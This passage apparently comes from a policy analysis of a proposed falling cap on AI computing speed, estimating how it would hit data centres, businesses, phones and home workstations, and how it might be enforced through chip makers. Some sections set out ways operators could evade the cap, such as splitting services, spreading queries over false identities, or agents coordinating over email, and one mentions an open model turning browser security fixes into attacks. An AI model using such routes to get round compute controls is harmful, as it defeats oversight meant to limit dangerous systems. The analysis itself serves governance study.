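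The proposal's wording doesn't settle which reading is right. Its main provision limits the compute rate of "AI model outputs", but the surrounding chapter describes a limit on an AI system made of connected networks and other software. The strictest risk tier covers "any model" above the cap, while the hardware controls apply to a cluster with high-speed connections. The cap's value came from one system doing one task, o3 solving a puzzle at a person's speed, but the conversion of the reporting line into about 1,000 H100s measures a cluster.

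Even if a regulator ignores the shortcut, it is unclear which computations belong in the causal graph. Aguirre wants a computation left out only if there is clear reason to think it made no difference. People whose requests share a batch don't see each other's text, but the size of the batch can alter rounding in the last digits of the arithmetic, which occasionally changes a word. An inspector who applied the rule literally might therefore count the whole batch. "Significant" human change is also undefined. An employee who rewrites an AI-drafted plan before giving it to another AI system presumably ends the chain, while one who only clicks "approve" presumably doesn't, though a company would have reason to claim that approval is enough.

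### One service measured four ways

Suppose a company serves Kimi K2.6 from ten data centres, each with a cluster of 50 connected GB200 racks. Because the model is open-weight, nine other companies run it on the same scale. In the table, the figure for a session is the computing it uses, and the other figures are the rated speed of the machines.

| Unit | What the regulator adds up | Sessions at once | FLOP/s | Compared with the cap of 10^20 |
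|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One person's conversation | 1 | 2 × 10^13 | 5 million times below |
| Cluster | 50 racks in one data centre | 570,000 | 3.6 × 10^19 | Below, but 36 times the reporting line |
| Operator | One company's ten clusters | 5.7 million | 3.6 × 10^20 | 3.6 times above |
| Model | All ten companies' copies | 57 million | 3.6 × 10^21 | 36 times above |

If the cap applied to the total computing speed of an operator or a model, the service would be illegal on the day the cap took effect. If the cap fell sixfold a year, it would drop to the speed of the cluster after seven months and to the speed of a session after 8.6 years.

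A cap per cluster is the easiest to check, because an inspector can count chips and cables. The biggest sites would already exceed it. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is seven times the cap if the regulator treats the site as one cluster. But an operator can avoid a per-cluster limit by building more, smaller clusters.

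A cap per operator prevents that, but it penalises companies for having many customers, and leading developers are growing quickly. Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If an operator's total speed grew as fast as Anthropic's spending while the cap fell sixfold each year, the ratio of its speed to the cap would grow 24-fold a year.

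A cap per model causes problems when the model runs on phones. If a billion phones run the same small model at 10^13 FLOP/s each, together they do 10^22 FLOP/s, a hundred times the starting cap, although each phone is seven orders of magnitude below it. That total is about a quarter of the combined 4-bit speed of all the Blackwell chips (NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300) sold by the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's count of about 48,000 racks. Ten million phones running the model at once would reach the cap, and 100,000 would reach the reporting line.

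People don't all use their phones at the same moment. If each owner ran the model for five minutes a day, the average would be about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is below the cap but 35 times the reporting line. Each phone also runs the model only for its own user, and no phone's output depends on another's, so under the causal graph they are a billion separate small systems. Adding up their speeds measures how popular the model is. Applying the cap to that total would also make the law hard to obey, because nobody controls every copy of a file that anyone can download. A developer's model could be banned because strangers ran too many copies, and a competitor could run extra copies to cause a ban.

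### How much computing ordinary services use

Companies publish token counts far more often than FLOP/s, but multiplying tokens per second by FLOP per token gives a rough conversion. The estimates here all use Kimi K2.6's 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Small models need much less, while the leading closed models may need more, since Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is considerably larger than Kimi K2.6.

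Google publishes the most about its usage. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives a total of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2026, seven times the figure a year earlier. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or 7.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s on a model like Kimi K2.6, nearly four-fifths of the starting cap. Part of this is business software that calls Google's models directly through an API. According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, that traffic was about 19 billion tokens a minute in May and nearly 32 billion by the third quarter, compared with 7 billion a year before. If the rest of Google's use grew at the same pace after May, the total is now about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is over the cap.

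That is probably too high, because Google is unlikely to use a trillion-parameter model for every search summary. With models of about 3 billion active parameters, the May total would be nearer 8 × 10^18. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor guide to how much people use the products, but computing effort is the relevant quantity for a limit on computing speed.

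Businesses vary widely in how much they use AI. Google says more than 375 of its cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the past year. A trillion tokens a year averages 32,000 tokens a second, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is one five-hundredth of the reporting line. Meta used far more. According to Epoch AI, its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, or about 23 million per employee per day. Nearly all of that was probably input to the models, such as program code, rather than text they generated.

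The three rows marked "illustration" in the next table use Meta's rate to imagine heavier use elsewhere. They suppose a company with 1,000 employees and a bank with 50,000, both using AI as intensively as Meta, and a hospital with 5,000 staff who each use a tenth as much. All figures are averages over 24 hours. The cap falls by a factor of six each year, to 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s after three years and 1.3 × 10^16 after five, and the reporting line stays at a hundredth of the cap.

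| Service | Tokens a second | FLOP/s | Today | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 315 | 2 × 10^13 | Below both | Below both | Below both |
| Google cloud customer, a trillion tokens a year | 32,000 | 2 × 10^15 | Below both | Below both | Must report |
| Hospital (illustration) | 140,000 | 9 × 10^15 | Below both | Must report | Must report |
| Company of 1,000 (illustration) | 270,000 | 1.7 × 10^16 | Below both | Must report | Over the cap |
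| Bank of 50,000 (illustration) | 14 million | 9 × 10^17 | Below both | Over the cap | Over the cap |
| Meta's staff | 23 million | 1.5 × 10^18 | Must report | Over the cap | Over the cap |
| Google, API only | 530 million | 3.4 × 10^19 | Must report | Over the cap | Over the cap |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 7.8 × 10^19 | Must report | Over the cap | Over the cap |

With threefold cuts, the cap would still be 4 × 10^17 after five years, and only the bank, Meta and Google would be over it.

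The averages don't account for peaks in use or for reused results. Staff who all work the same eight hours produce peaks up to three times the average, which would put the hospital over the cap in the fifth year. But providers save the results of text they have already processed, which reduces the computing needed. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the text going into the model for Apple's software engineers is of this kind. A firm with that pattern of use would need about a quarter of the computing shown.

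Owning the hardware makes a firm's computing use look larger. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on site might buy a server with eight B200 chips, which has a dense 4-bit speed of 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, eight times what its staff use on average. Under Aguirre's cluster shortcut, the hospital would exceed the cap after four years instead of 5.2, because its server sits idle most of the time.

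The table also assumes that each service's computing stays constant because the firm uses better software to run better models. A firm that wanted only the same answers to the same number of questions could let its computing fall along with the cap, and would reach the cap only if its use grew. If the company of 1,000 tripled its token use every year, it would reach the cap after 7.9 years. If its use grew sevenfold a year, as Google's did, it would take 4.4 years. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens processed worldwide has recently grown around tenfold a year, so the constant-computing dates are a reasonable guess for firms that keep expanding their use of AI.

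### What a firm would do at the limit

The simplest response is to use less computing. A firm can move work to the night, shorten prompts or give routine jobs to a smaller model. Providers already ration computing in similar ways when chips are scarce. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Moving work to quieter hours helps only until the load is even. In the fifth year, the company of 1,000 would have to cut its average computing by a quarter, and a year later by seven-eighths.

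A speed limit slows a system down as intended, but the system can still finish the same work later. At a cap of 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the 10^21 FLOP that o3 probably spent on one puzzle would take about 22 hours. The separate limit on total computing, 10^27 FLOP, is a million times larger than that, so it wouldn't prevent this unless the agency had lowered it as well.

Alternatively, the firm could divide its service, giving each department its own assistant on its own server, with each server below the limit. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that developers could claim their computing was spread over several models, and that there is no agreed way to measure how much computing belongs to one model. Whether dividing the service defeats the cap depends on whether the assistants work together. If the legal and sales departments' assistants never exchange anything, the firm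 has two smaller systems, but if they pass work to each other, it has one system running on two servers.

A limit on tightly connected clusters would miss the second case. Training a large model usually needs very fast links between chips, so Aguirre's hardware controls check for them. AI agents that cooperate by writing to each other need very little bandwidth, because 35 tokens a second is only a couple of hundred bytes of text. They could work together over an ordinary office network, or by email.

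A firm could also give up its own machines and buy capacity from a large licensed host. That would suit regulators, who would have fewer companies to inspect. But a host that serves thousands of businesses would exceed a per-operator cap long before any of its customers did. The arrangement works only if the regulator counts each customer separately or lets the host exceed the cap. Letting the host exceed it would turn a ban into a licence for the biggest companies. The hospital would also have to send patient data outside the hospital. And a customer could open many accounts. Ansari lists spreading queries over many false identities among the ways users could evade controls on inference. Ansari also notes that hosts would be checking vast numbers of small requests, many sent by software, instead of a few large customers renting machines for months.

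Finally, the firm could ask for an exemption. Aguirre's liability rules suggest how one might look, since they excuse "narrow" systems, meaning those designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A hospital's model for reading X-rays would probably qualify, and so would a bank's fraud detector. Many firms, though, now do narrow jobs with general models. A bank that tells a general chatbot to answer only mortgage questions has a narrow use, but nobody designed or trained the model for it, and a different instruction would make it a general assistant again. Exempting such firms would let general models run above the cap under a narrow label, while refusing them would leave out much of ordinary business. To claim an exemption for a narrow system, a developer also needs a safety case that an agency or accredited auditor approves, and few mid-sized firms could write one.

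### Would counting by session spare ordinary business?

Aguirre expects AI to remain "an enormous industry" under the restrictions. In *Keep the Future Human* he argues that companies would invest in making smaller models better and more specialised, and that some of today's most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow and use far less computing than the caps allow. This argument is convincing for the starting cap but weaker after the cap has fallen for five years, when a company of 1,000 people that used AI as heavily as Meta would exceed it.

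Applying the cap to each session would resolve most of the complaint. A conversation with a trillion-parameter model uses a five-millionth of the starting cap, so the hospital, the bank and even Google could serve as many people as they liked for more than eight years. It would also solve the phone problem, because each phone would count separately. The cap would still limit a system that devoted a huge cluster to one problem, which fits Aguirre's reasoning because he derived 10^20 from that case.

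A per-session cap would not limit how many ordinary sessions could work together. Aguirre says the world doesn't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", but under this cap an operator could divide a research project among a million copies, each as slow as a person's chatbot, and combine what they produced. A million sessions with Kimi K2.6 would use about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Even a per-cluster cap would allow that at first, but after three annual sixfold cuts a cluster at the cap could run only about 23,000 such sessions, and after five cuts about 640.

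Instead of dividing the work among copies, an operator can put the same question to thousands of sessions and keep the best answer. This is a standard way to make up for a smaller training run with extra inference. Under a per-session cap, the operator could do all the sampling without any session coming near the limit.

Counting by causal graph handles this better than counting by session. If thousands of copies contribute to one answer, a change in any of their results could change the answer, so their computing counts together. Five hundred doctors who each ask their own questions are five hundred separate users, while one manager who sets five hundred agents to work on a single project is running one system. Such a rule would not affect most current chatbot use but would still count a large team of agents as one system.

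To apply the rule, though, a regulator would need to know which sessions read each other's output and where a person stepped in. A cluster's speed is visible from outside, but learning those facts would require reading the messages, and different hosts may be running the copies. The rule would also spare fewer businesses as they handed more work to agents. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that people already use the Gemini app for "complex, multi-step agentic queries", as Rijo reported, and more than a billion people use it each month.

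## What local models can do on workstations, laptops and phones

Counting sessions is simple when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is one machine, one user and usually one conversation. If the cap fell sixfold a year, it would reach the rated speed of a desktop AI workstation in about five years and that of a phone in about seven. Whether that would prevent anything dangerous depends on what such machines can do. Gaming cards now run models that score about as well on tests as the best commercial models did roughly a year earlier, but those models seem to fall further behind on long tasks they have to carry out alone. The main constraint on running models locally is memory, which a cap on FLOP/s doesn't limit.

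### Which models fit on which machine

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in memory close to the chip. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a model a gaming card can hold if the weights are 4-bit numbers. Each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, the intermediate results for an 8,000-token conversation take about 7 GB, and the supporting software takes about 2 GB. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, has room for about 27 billion parameters, and the 32 GB RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, its intermediate results need around 16 GB, which leaves the RTX 5090 with room for only about 25 billion parameters.

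Some computers hold much more because their main processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI, reports that memory in consumer hardware grew from 10–20 GB in 2020 to 128–512 GB in 2025.

Most new local models also use only a few of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. *local llm guide 2026 summer* (2026), by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes almost all the new models of mid-2026 as mixture-of-experts models and notes that their makers now supply 4-bit versions themselves. Meta's Muse Glimmer is an exception, as it uses all 30 billion of its parameters for every token, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop*. Meta released it in August 2026 as a model light enough for one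 computer (Dent, 2026, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*). In *From RTX to Spark*, NVIDIA recommends its own Nemotron models for AI agents on local machines.

The table gives examples for each kind of machine, with sizes worked out at 0.54 bytes per parameter.

| Machine | Model | Maker | Parameters (active per token) | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 4 billion | 2 GB |
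| 24 GB card | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Google | 26 billion (4 billion) | 14 GB |
| 32 GB card | Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion (all) | 16 GB |
| 32 GB card | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion (3 billion) | 19 GB |
| 128 GB workstation | Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 120 billion | 65 GB |
| 128 GB workstation | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 120 billion (under 20 billion) | 65 GB |
| 748 GB workstation | Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 590 GB |

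The last row needs a machine like Dell's Pro Max with NVIDIA's GB300 chip, a desk-side computer in the class of the DGX Station.

Some developers no longer try to fit the whole model into fast memory. In November 2026 the company Edge0 (2026) released a 145-billion-parameter open-weight model for laptops that uses only about 10 billion parameters at each step. The software keeps the most frequently used "experts", the blocks of parameters that the model switches between, in the graphics processor's memory and fetches others when needed. In Edge0's own tests, the model writes more than 80 tokens a second and uses at most 29 GB of memory. That figure probably covers only the graphics processor's memory, because Edge0 also describes a 40 GB library of experts in the laptop's ordinary memory and another 48 GB of vocabulary data on its drive. Edge0 also runs a 35-billion-parameter model on an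 iPhone 18 Pro Max at 37 tokens a second in about 2.5 GB. Even a heavily compressed model of that size would normally need about 20 GB.

In an extreme case, a project called Colibrì ran a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 GB of memory. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes the result as slow but promising. The model is 60 times the size of the computer's memory, so the computer has to keep fetching weights from slower storage.

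### Why a fast chip waits for its memory

To write one token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory. For a model with 8 billion active parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, that means reading 4 GB per token. If a phone's memory can deliver 80 GB a second, the model can write at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

Generating those tokens takes little arithmetic. At two FLOP per active parameter, each token needs 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, so 20 tokens a second need 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is about 1% of the 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s used earlier as a phone's rating, which leaves about 99% of the processor's capacity idle.

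The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. A model twice as large needs twice the FLOP for each token but writes half as many tokens, so

speed in use = 2 × memory bandwidth / bytes per parameter

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory delivers each second. At 4 bits this comes to four FLOP for every byte. One person's conversation on a given machine uses about the same FLOP/s with a small model as with a large one.

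Saad-Falcon and colleagues' test of an iPhone 16 Pro fits this account. They ran the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, at 4 bits on three machines:

| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 GB/s | 36.8 seconds |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max chip) | 546 GB/s | 3.5 seconds |
| Workstation with an RTX 6000 Ada card | 960 GB/s | 2.5 seconds |

The Mac has nine times the phone's memory bandwidth and took about a tenth of the time. The workstation card has 16 times the phone's bandwidth and took a fifteenth of the time. The paper concludes that local machines are short of memory bandwidth and specialised circuits rather than raw FLOP.

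Mixture-of-experts models are fast on such machines because they read less data from memory for each token. On the Mac, Muse Glimmer would have to read 15 GB per token, which would limit it to 36 tokens a second. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is slightly larger but reads only 1.5 GB per token, which would allow up to 360 tokens a second.

A chip gets closer to its rated speed when it reads the weights once for several tokens. Data centres do this to serve hundreds of people at once, and it happens on a laptop in three situations. The first is reading a prompt, when the model processes many tokens together. Edge0 reports that its laptop model reads more than 1,100 tokens a second. With 10 billion active parameters, that takes about 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 14 times the rate used in writing. The second is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together.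 This makes writing 1.4 to 2.4 times faster in the cases Classmethod cites. The third is running several conversations or agents at once. A 128 GB workstation running a 120-billion-parameter model has room for about eight conversations at Epoch AI's allowance of 7 GB each.

### A cap on rated speed and a cap on speed in use

A falling cap reaches a machine years earlier if it applies to the machine's rating rather than its actual computing speed. The next table assumes one conversation at 4 bits, a cap that falls sixfold a year from 10^20 FLOP/s, and machines whose ratings and memory bandwidth both improve 1.3-fold a year. The Mac's rating is the rough figure used earlier for laptops.

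| Machine | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Speed in use (FLOP/s) | Cap reaches the rating | Cap reaches the speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 3.5 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 7.2 years | 9.7 years |
| Mac with M4 Max | 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 6.7 years | 8.6 years |
| One B200 data-centre chip | 9 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 4.5 years | 7.3 years |

The choice between capping rated speed and capping speed in use also changes which machines are covered. At 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a cap on rated speed would cover a top gaming card, rated at 4 × 10^14, even if its owner only played games. It would not cover the Mac, which can hold a model four times as large as any that fits on the card. A cap on speed in use would cover neither at that level. If it fell to around 2 × 10^12, it would apply to somebody asking a chatbot on the Mac for a recipe, but not to somebody playing games on a far more powerful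 card.

A cap based on a computer's rated speed is easier to enforce because the rating doesn't change and anyone can look it up. But the rating is a poor guide to AI use on a machine that one person owns. Speed in use is closer to what the cap is meant to limit, but it can rise tenfold when the owner pastes in a long document. A regulator would therefore have to choose between limiting the peak and limiting the average on home computers, as with commercial services.

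### Have memory prices slowed local AI?

A rise in memory prices would slow local AI without changing the dates when the limits reach ordinary computers, which depend only on FLOP/s. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that sustained increases could delay the spread of larger models to people's own machines, but they don't estimate by how much. The evidence from 2026 is indirect. According to Edge0, memory limits kept most on-device models below 10 billion parameters until September 2026. Edge0's own much larger models followed within weeks. According to Classmethod's guide, machines with 128 GB are gaining ground on the 24 GB cards that dominated in January.

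So there is no sign that developers have had to switch to smaller models. These releases suggest that developers are working hard to use less memory, which they would have reason to do if memory were expensive. The releases don't show how many people can afford a 128 GB machine.

A rise in memory prices would probably set local AI back by months rather than years. If memory doubled in price, the same money would buy room for a model half the size. If the trend in *Densing Law of LLMs* holds, new models of that size would match the larger one in about three and a half months, except in factual knowledge.

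### How many questions a local model can answer

The largest test of local models is the one in *Intelligence per Watt*. Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. They ran more than 20 such models on eight main types of hardware, from workstation cards and an Apple desktop to data-centre chips, and later added the iPhone. The questions came from four collections:

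- 500,000 real prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT
- 500,000 reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics
- 12,000 multiple-choice questions that test general knowledge
- 26,500 multiple-choice questions from 285 graduate-level fields

Each test was a single question with a single reply. A multiple-choice reply passed if it gave the correct letter. For the reasoning questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each reply with a reference answer. For the chat prompts, it compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and the local model passed if its reply won or tied.

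The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. A 14-billion-parameter model got 60.0%, an 8-billion-parameter model 57.5% and a 4-billion-parameter model 49.6%. The headline figure of 88.7% is the share that at least one of the local models got right, so reaching it would require always knowing which model to ask.

That figure is generous because the more models there are, the likelier it is that one of them is right by luck. If twenty models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 88% of questions with ten options, the format of the general-knowledge questions. The paper acknowledges this selection effect in explaining why its local models together beat three leading commercial models on three of the four collections. The figures for single models are more relevant to a person running one model on one computer. The bar for chat is also lower than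 the term "frontier model" suggests. On the three other collections, Qwen3-235B averaged 71.8%, about six percentage points behind GPT-5.

The best local model handled 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. Together, the local models handled over 93% of questions in creative fields and 60% in architecture and engineering.

The best local model handled 23.2% of questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from bigger machines, since each year's model ran on that year's hardware, and memory grew from 24 GB to 48 GB to 128 GB. But better models account for much of it. The 2024 model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, handled twice as many questions as a 2023 model nearly six times its size, and a 2025 model the same size as Llama improved on that by another nine percentage points.

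Success on the hardest reasoning questions barely improved. Questions were graded by the size of the smallest model that could solve them in August 2025, and the success rate in the top grade, about a sixth of the sample, rose from 3.3% to 4.7% in two years. The small gain is partly a result of the grading, because the top grade consists of the questions that the 2025 models failed. In the next grade down, the success rate rose from 8% to 32%.

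On the phone, Qwen3-4B got 38.0% of questions right at 4 bits, compared with 44.5% on the Mac. The paper attributes the difference to the phone's coarser compression and its 8 GB of memory. The phone drew 9.5 watts to the Mac's 240 and got about seven times as many right answers per watt, but a user had to wait more than half a minute for each one.

In a simulated day of 80 million queries, a system that picked the right model 80% of the time and sent easy questions to users' own machines cut total computing by 62%. A commercial provider close to a per-operator cap would therefore have a strong reason to move much of its chat traffic onto its customers' laptops.

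### How far behind the frontier local models are

In an August 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured how far the best models that fit on a gaming card lag behind the best models of any size. It used two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a composite index by the firm Artificial Analysis, and ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of anonymous replies. For each measure, it fitted a trend line to each group of models and calculated the time between the two lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the composite index, a little over 7 on the two tests and 12.4 on LM Arena.

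Epoch AI cautions that the lag may be somewhat longer in practice, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. The lag was longest when measured by users' votes, which are harder to train for. But the analysis left out models that don't fit entirely in the card's memory, and Epoch AI expects including them would shorten the lag slightly.

Later scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, give a rough update. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9. It was released in February and is listed as a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, a size that fits on a 32 GB card at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3, released ten months before Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 147.3, and the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158.2.

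The best open-weight models are too big for a gaming card or a laptop, but they are closer to the frontier than the ones that fit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates of how far open-weight models lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) made a similar calculation on 3 December with a different index. He looked up when a publicly available commercial model had first reached each open model's score.

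| What is behind | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Open-weight models, general capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
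| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

Raschka's figures depend on the day he calculated them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. He also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

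Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with secret questions. If developers also tune models that fit on a graphics card to public tests, Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months is too short as well.

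### Long tasks done alone

Most of these tests grade answers to questions. Aguirre's caps target systems that act for long periods with little supervision, and there is less evidence of how well local models do that.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. Open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any one time they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks about 12 hours long, so an open model of the same date would be able to complete tasks of roughly seven hours.

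Mozilla also found that this length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on that era's tests. In each era, a leading laboratory jumped ahead with a new method. Open models then closed the gap, each time in about half as long as the time before, but another new method would open it again.

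They also warn against reading too much into the scores. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own composite of agent tests, but they prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of Anthropic's better tools. They also note that developers can train a model on close copies of a public test's tasks.

These comparisons concern the largest open models. For machines that people own, the best direct evidence is a small extension to *Intelligence per Watt*, which ran the same open models on a 128 GB Mac and on a server with eight H100s. It used 165 general-assistant tasks that require tools, from a test called GAIA, and 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench.

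| Model | Test | Server | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Terminal-Bench | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Terminal-Bench | 30.4% | 28.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GAIA | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | GAIA | 8.6% | 6.4% |

Moving a model from the server to the Mac lowered its score by about two percentage points, so the low scores come from the models rather than the machine. But the Mac took 10 to 12 times as long as the server. Qwen3-30B, the only model in the table small enough for a gaming card, finished about one GAIA task in 16. The paper calls the test a sanity check because it covers only 245 tasks, and it includes no leading commercial model for comparison.

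Nobody has published how far models that fit on a graphics card lag behind the frontier on long tasks, but we can guess from the two trends. If they were a year behind and the length of tasks frontier models can do doubled every 5.5 months, they would manage tasks about 4.5 times shorter, or under three hours when frontier models can do 12-hour tasks. The lag on public tests was already 6 to 12 months, so the lag on long tasks may be more than a year.

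People who use local models tend to describe using them for short jobs. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, used a local model almost daily for about six weeks for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining his software (quoted in Willison, 2026). He ran it on a powerful Mac and an RTX 5090, and found it helpful but "nothing really impressive". Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, while closed laboratories may keep an advantage by training on feedback from their users.

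### Is this what the cap was meant to stop?

The cap could reach a machine that does nothing dangerous, or a machine could become dangerous long before the cap reaches it.

Aguirre based his cap on o3's heavy use of computing on ARC-AGI puzzles. At its normal settings, o3 scores about the same on general tests as a model that now fits on a gaming card rated at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a 250,000th of the cap. If the cap was meant to keep o3's ordinary abilities out of people's homes, it failed about a year after o3 came out, and it would not fall to the card's speed for another six years.

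Aguirre's concern, though, is systems that are also autonomous and much faster than people. A local model can already be fast. On the 960 GB/s workstation card, a model with 3 billion active parameters could write up to 640 tokens a second, about 90 times the speed of human thought by Aguirre's estimate. It would use about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap is about 26 million times higher. But the model can't work well for long without help, and the cap doesn't directly measure speed of thought or quality of work.

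The period between those two dates is more worrying. Suppose a tool-only regime began tomorrow and stopped the most capable systems from improving. Small models would keep catching up. If that still took about a year, or even two, a gaming card could run models as capable as those systems four or five years before a cap falling sixfold a year applied to it. During that time anyone could legally run such models at home, one or a few at a time. Small models are trained partly on the output of more capable ones, so their progress might slow once they had caught up, but not before.

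How much this matters depends on what the best systems could do at the start and on how many copies it takes to cause harm. The cap would still prevent one operator from running a hundred thousand copies together on a single job, but for some kinds of harm a few would be enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

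The opposite error, capping devices too early, would come later and affect more people. The cap is supposed to reach phones when they can do what a 10^20 FLOP/s system could do when the rule began. But the formula uses a phone's rated speed, and a phone running a chat model uses only about 1% of that. If memory bandwidth keeps limiting phones as it does now, a cap based on rated speed would reach them about two years before they could do what it is meant to prevent.

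## What regulating everyday machines would require

A falling cap that reaches gaming cards or phones will have no effect on them unless somebody can enforce it there. The people who propose caps have planned enforcement for data centres, where a regulator would deal with a few dozen companies. Enforcing the same rule in homes would take different tools and the cooperation of far more people.

### Why the proposals promise little intrusion

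In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that a worldwide limit on AI computing would not need intrusive surveillance, because only a few companies design and make AI chips. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the chips' circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a handful of firms, including NVIDIA, AMD and Google, design them. With these companies' cooperation, a government can find out where the chips go and require controls inside them. The chips would report only how much they compute, and Aguirre would let outsiders inspect the reporting software to confirm that it records nothing else.

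The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also identifies computing hardware as a promising point of control, because frontier AI requires it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari adds three practical advantages. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can use export controls and licences to deny people access to advanced chips, and anyone can count operations.

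In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to control AI development. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections. He compares this to the American rules for Xanax, which apply to drug factories and pharmacies and leave most other people alone. An H100 costs about $40,000, he writes, so anyone whose computer cost less can be sure it doesn't contain one. Finding the existing chips would also be fairly easy, because most of them are in giant data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the planners' estimate that they could trace 98.5% of them.

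Plan A limits the training of AI models but doesn't cap how fast a person's own computer runs one. Alexander's defence is therefore a good answer to people who worry about their laptops under Plan A, but it doesn't address a speed cap that falls every year.

### How the promise breaks

If the cap falls sixfold a year, it reaches the newest top gaming cards after about six years. Manufacturing has hardly changed at that point. TSMC also makes the chips for iPhones and for many of NVIDIA's gaming cards, so a regulator could still give orders to a few companies at the start of the supply chain.

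A data-centre chip goes from NVIDIA to a server maker and then to a company with a known address, but a gaming card goes through a wholesaler and a shop to a private buyer, who may sell it to a stranger a few years later. Tracing 98.5% of gaming cards would mean keeping track of cards in millions of households.

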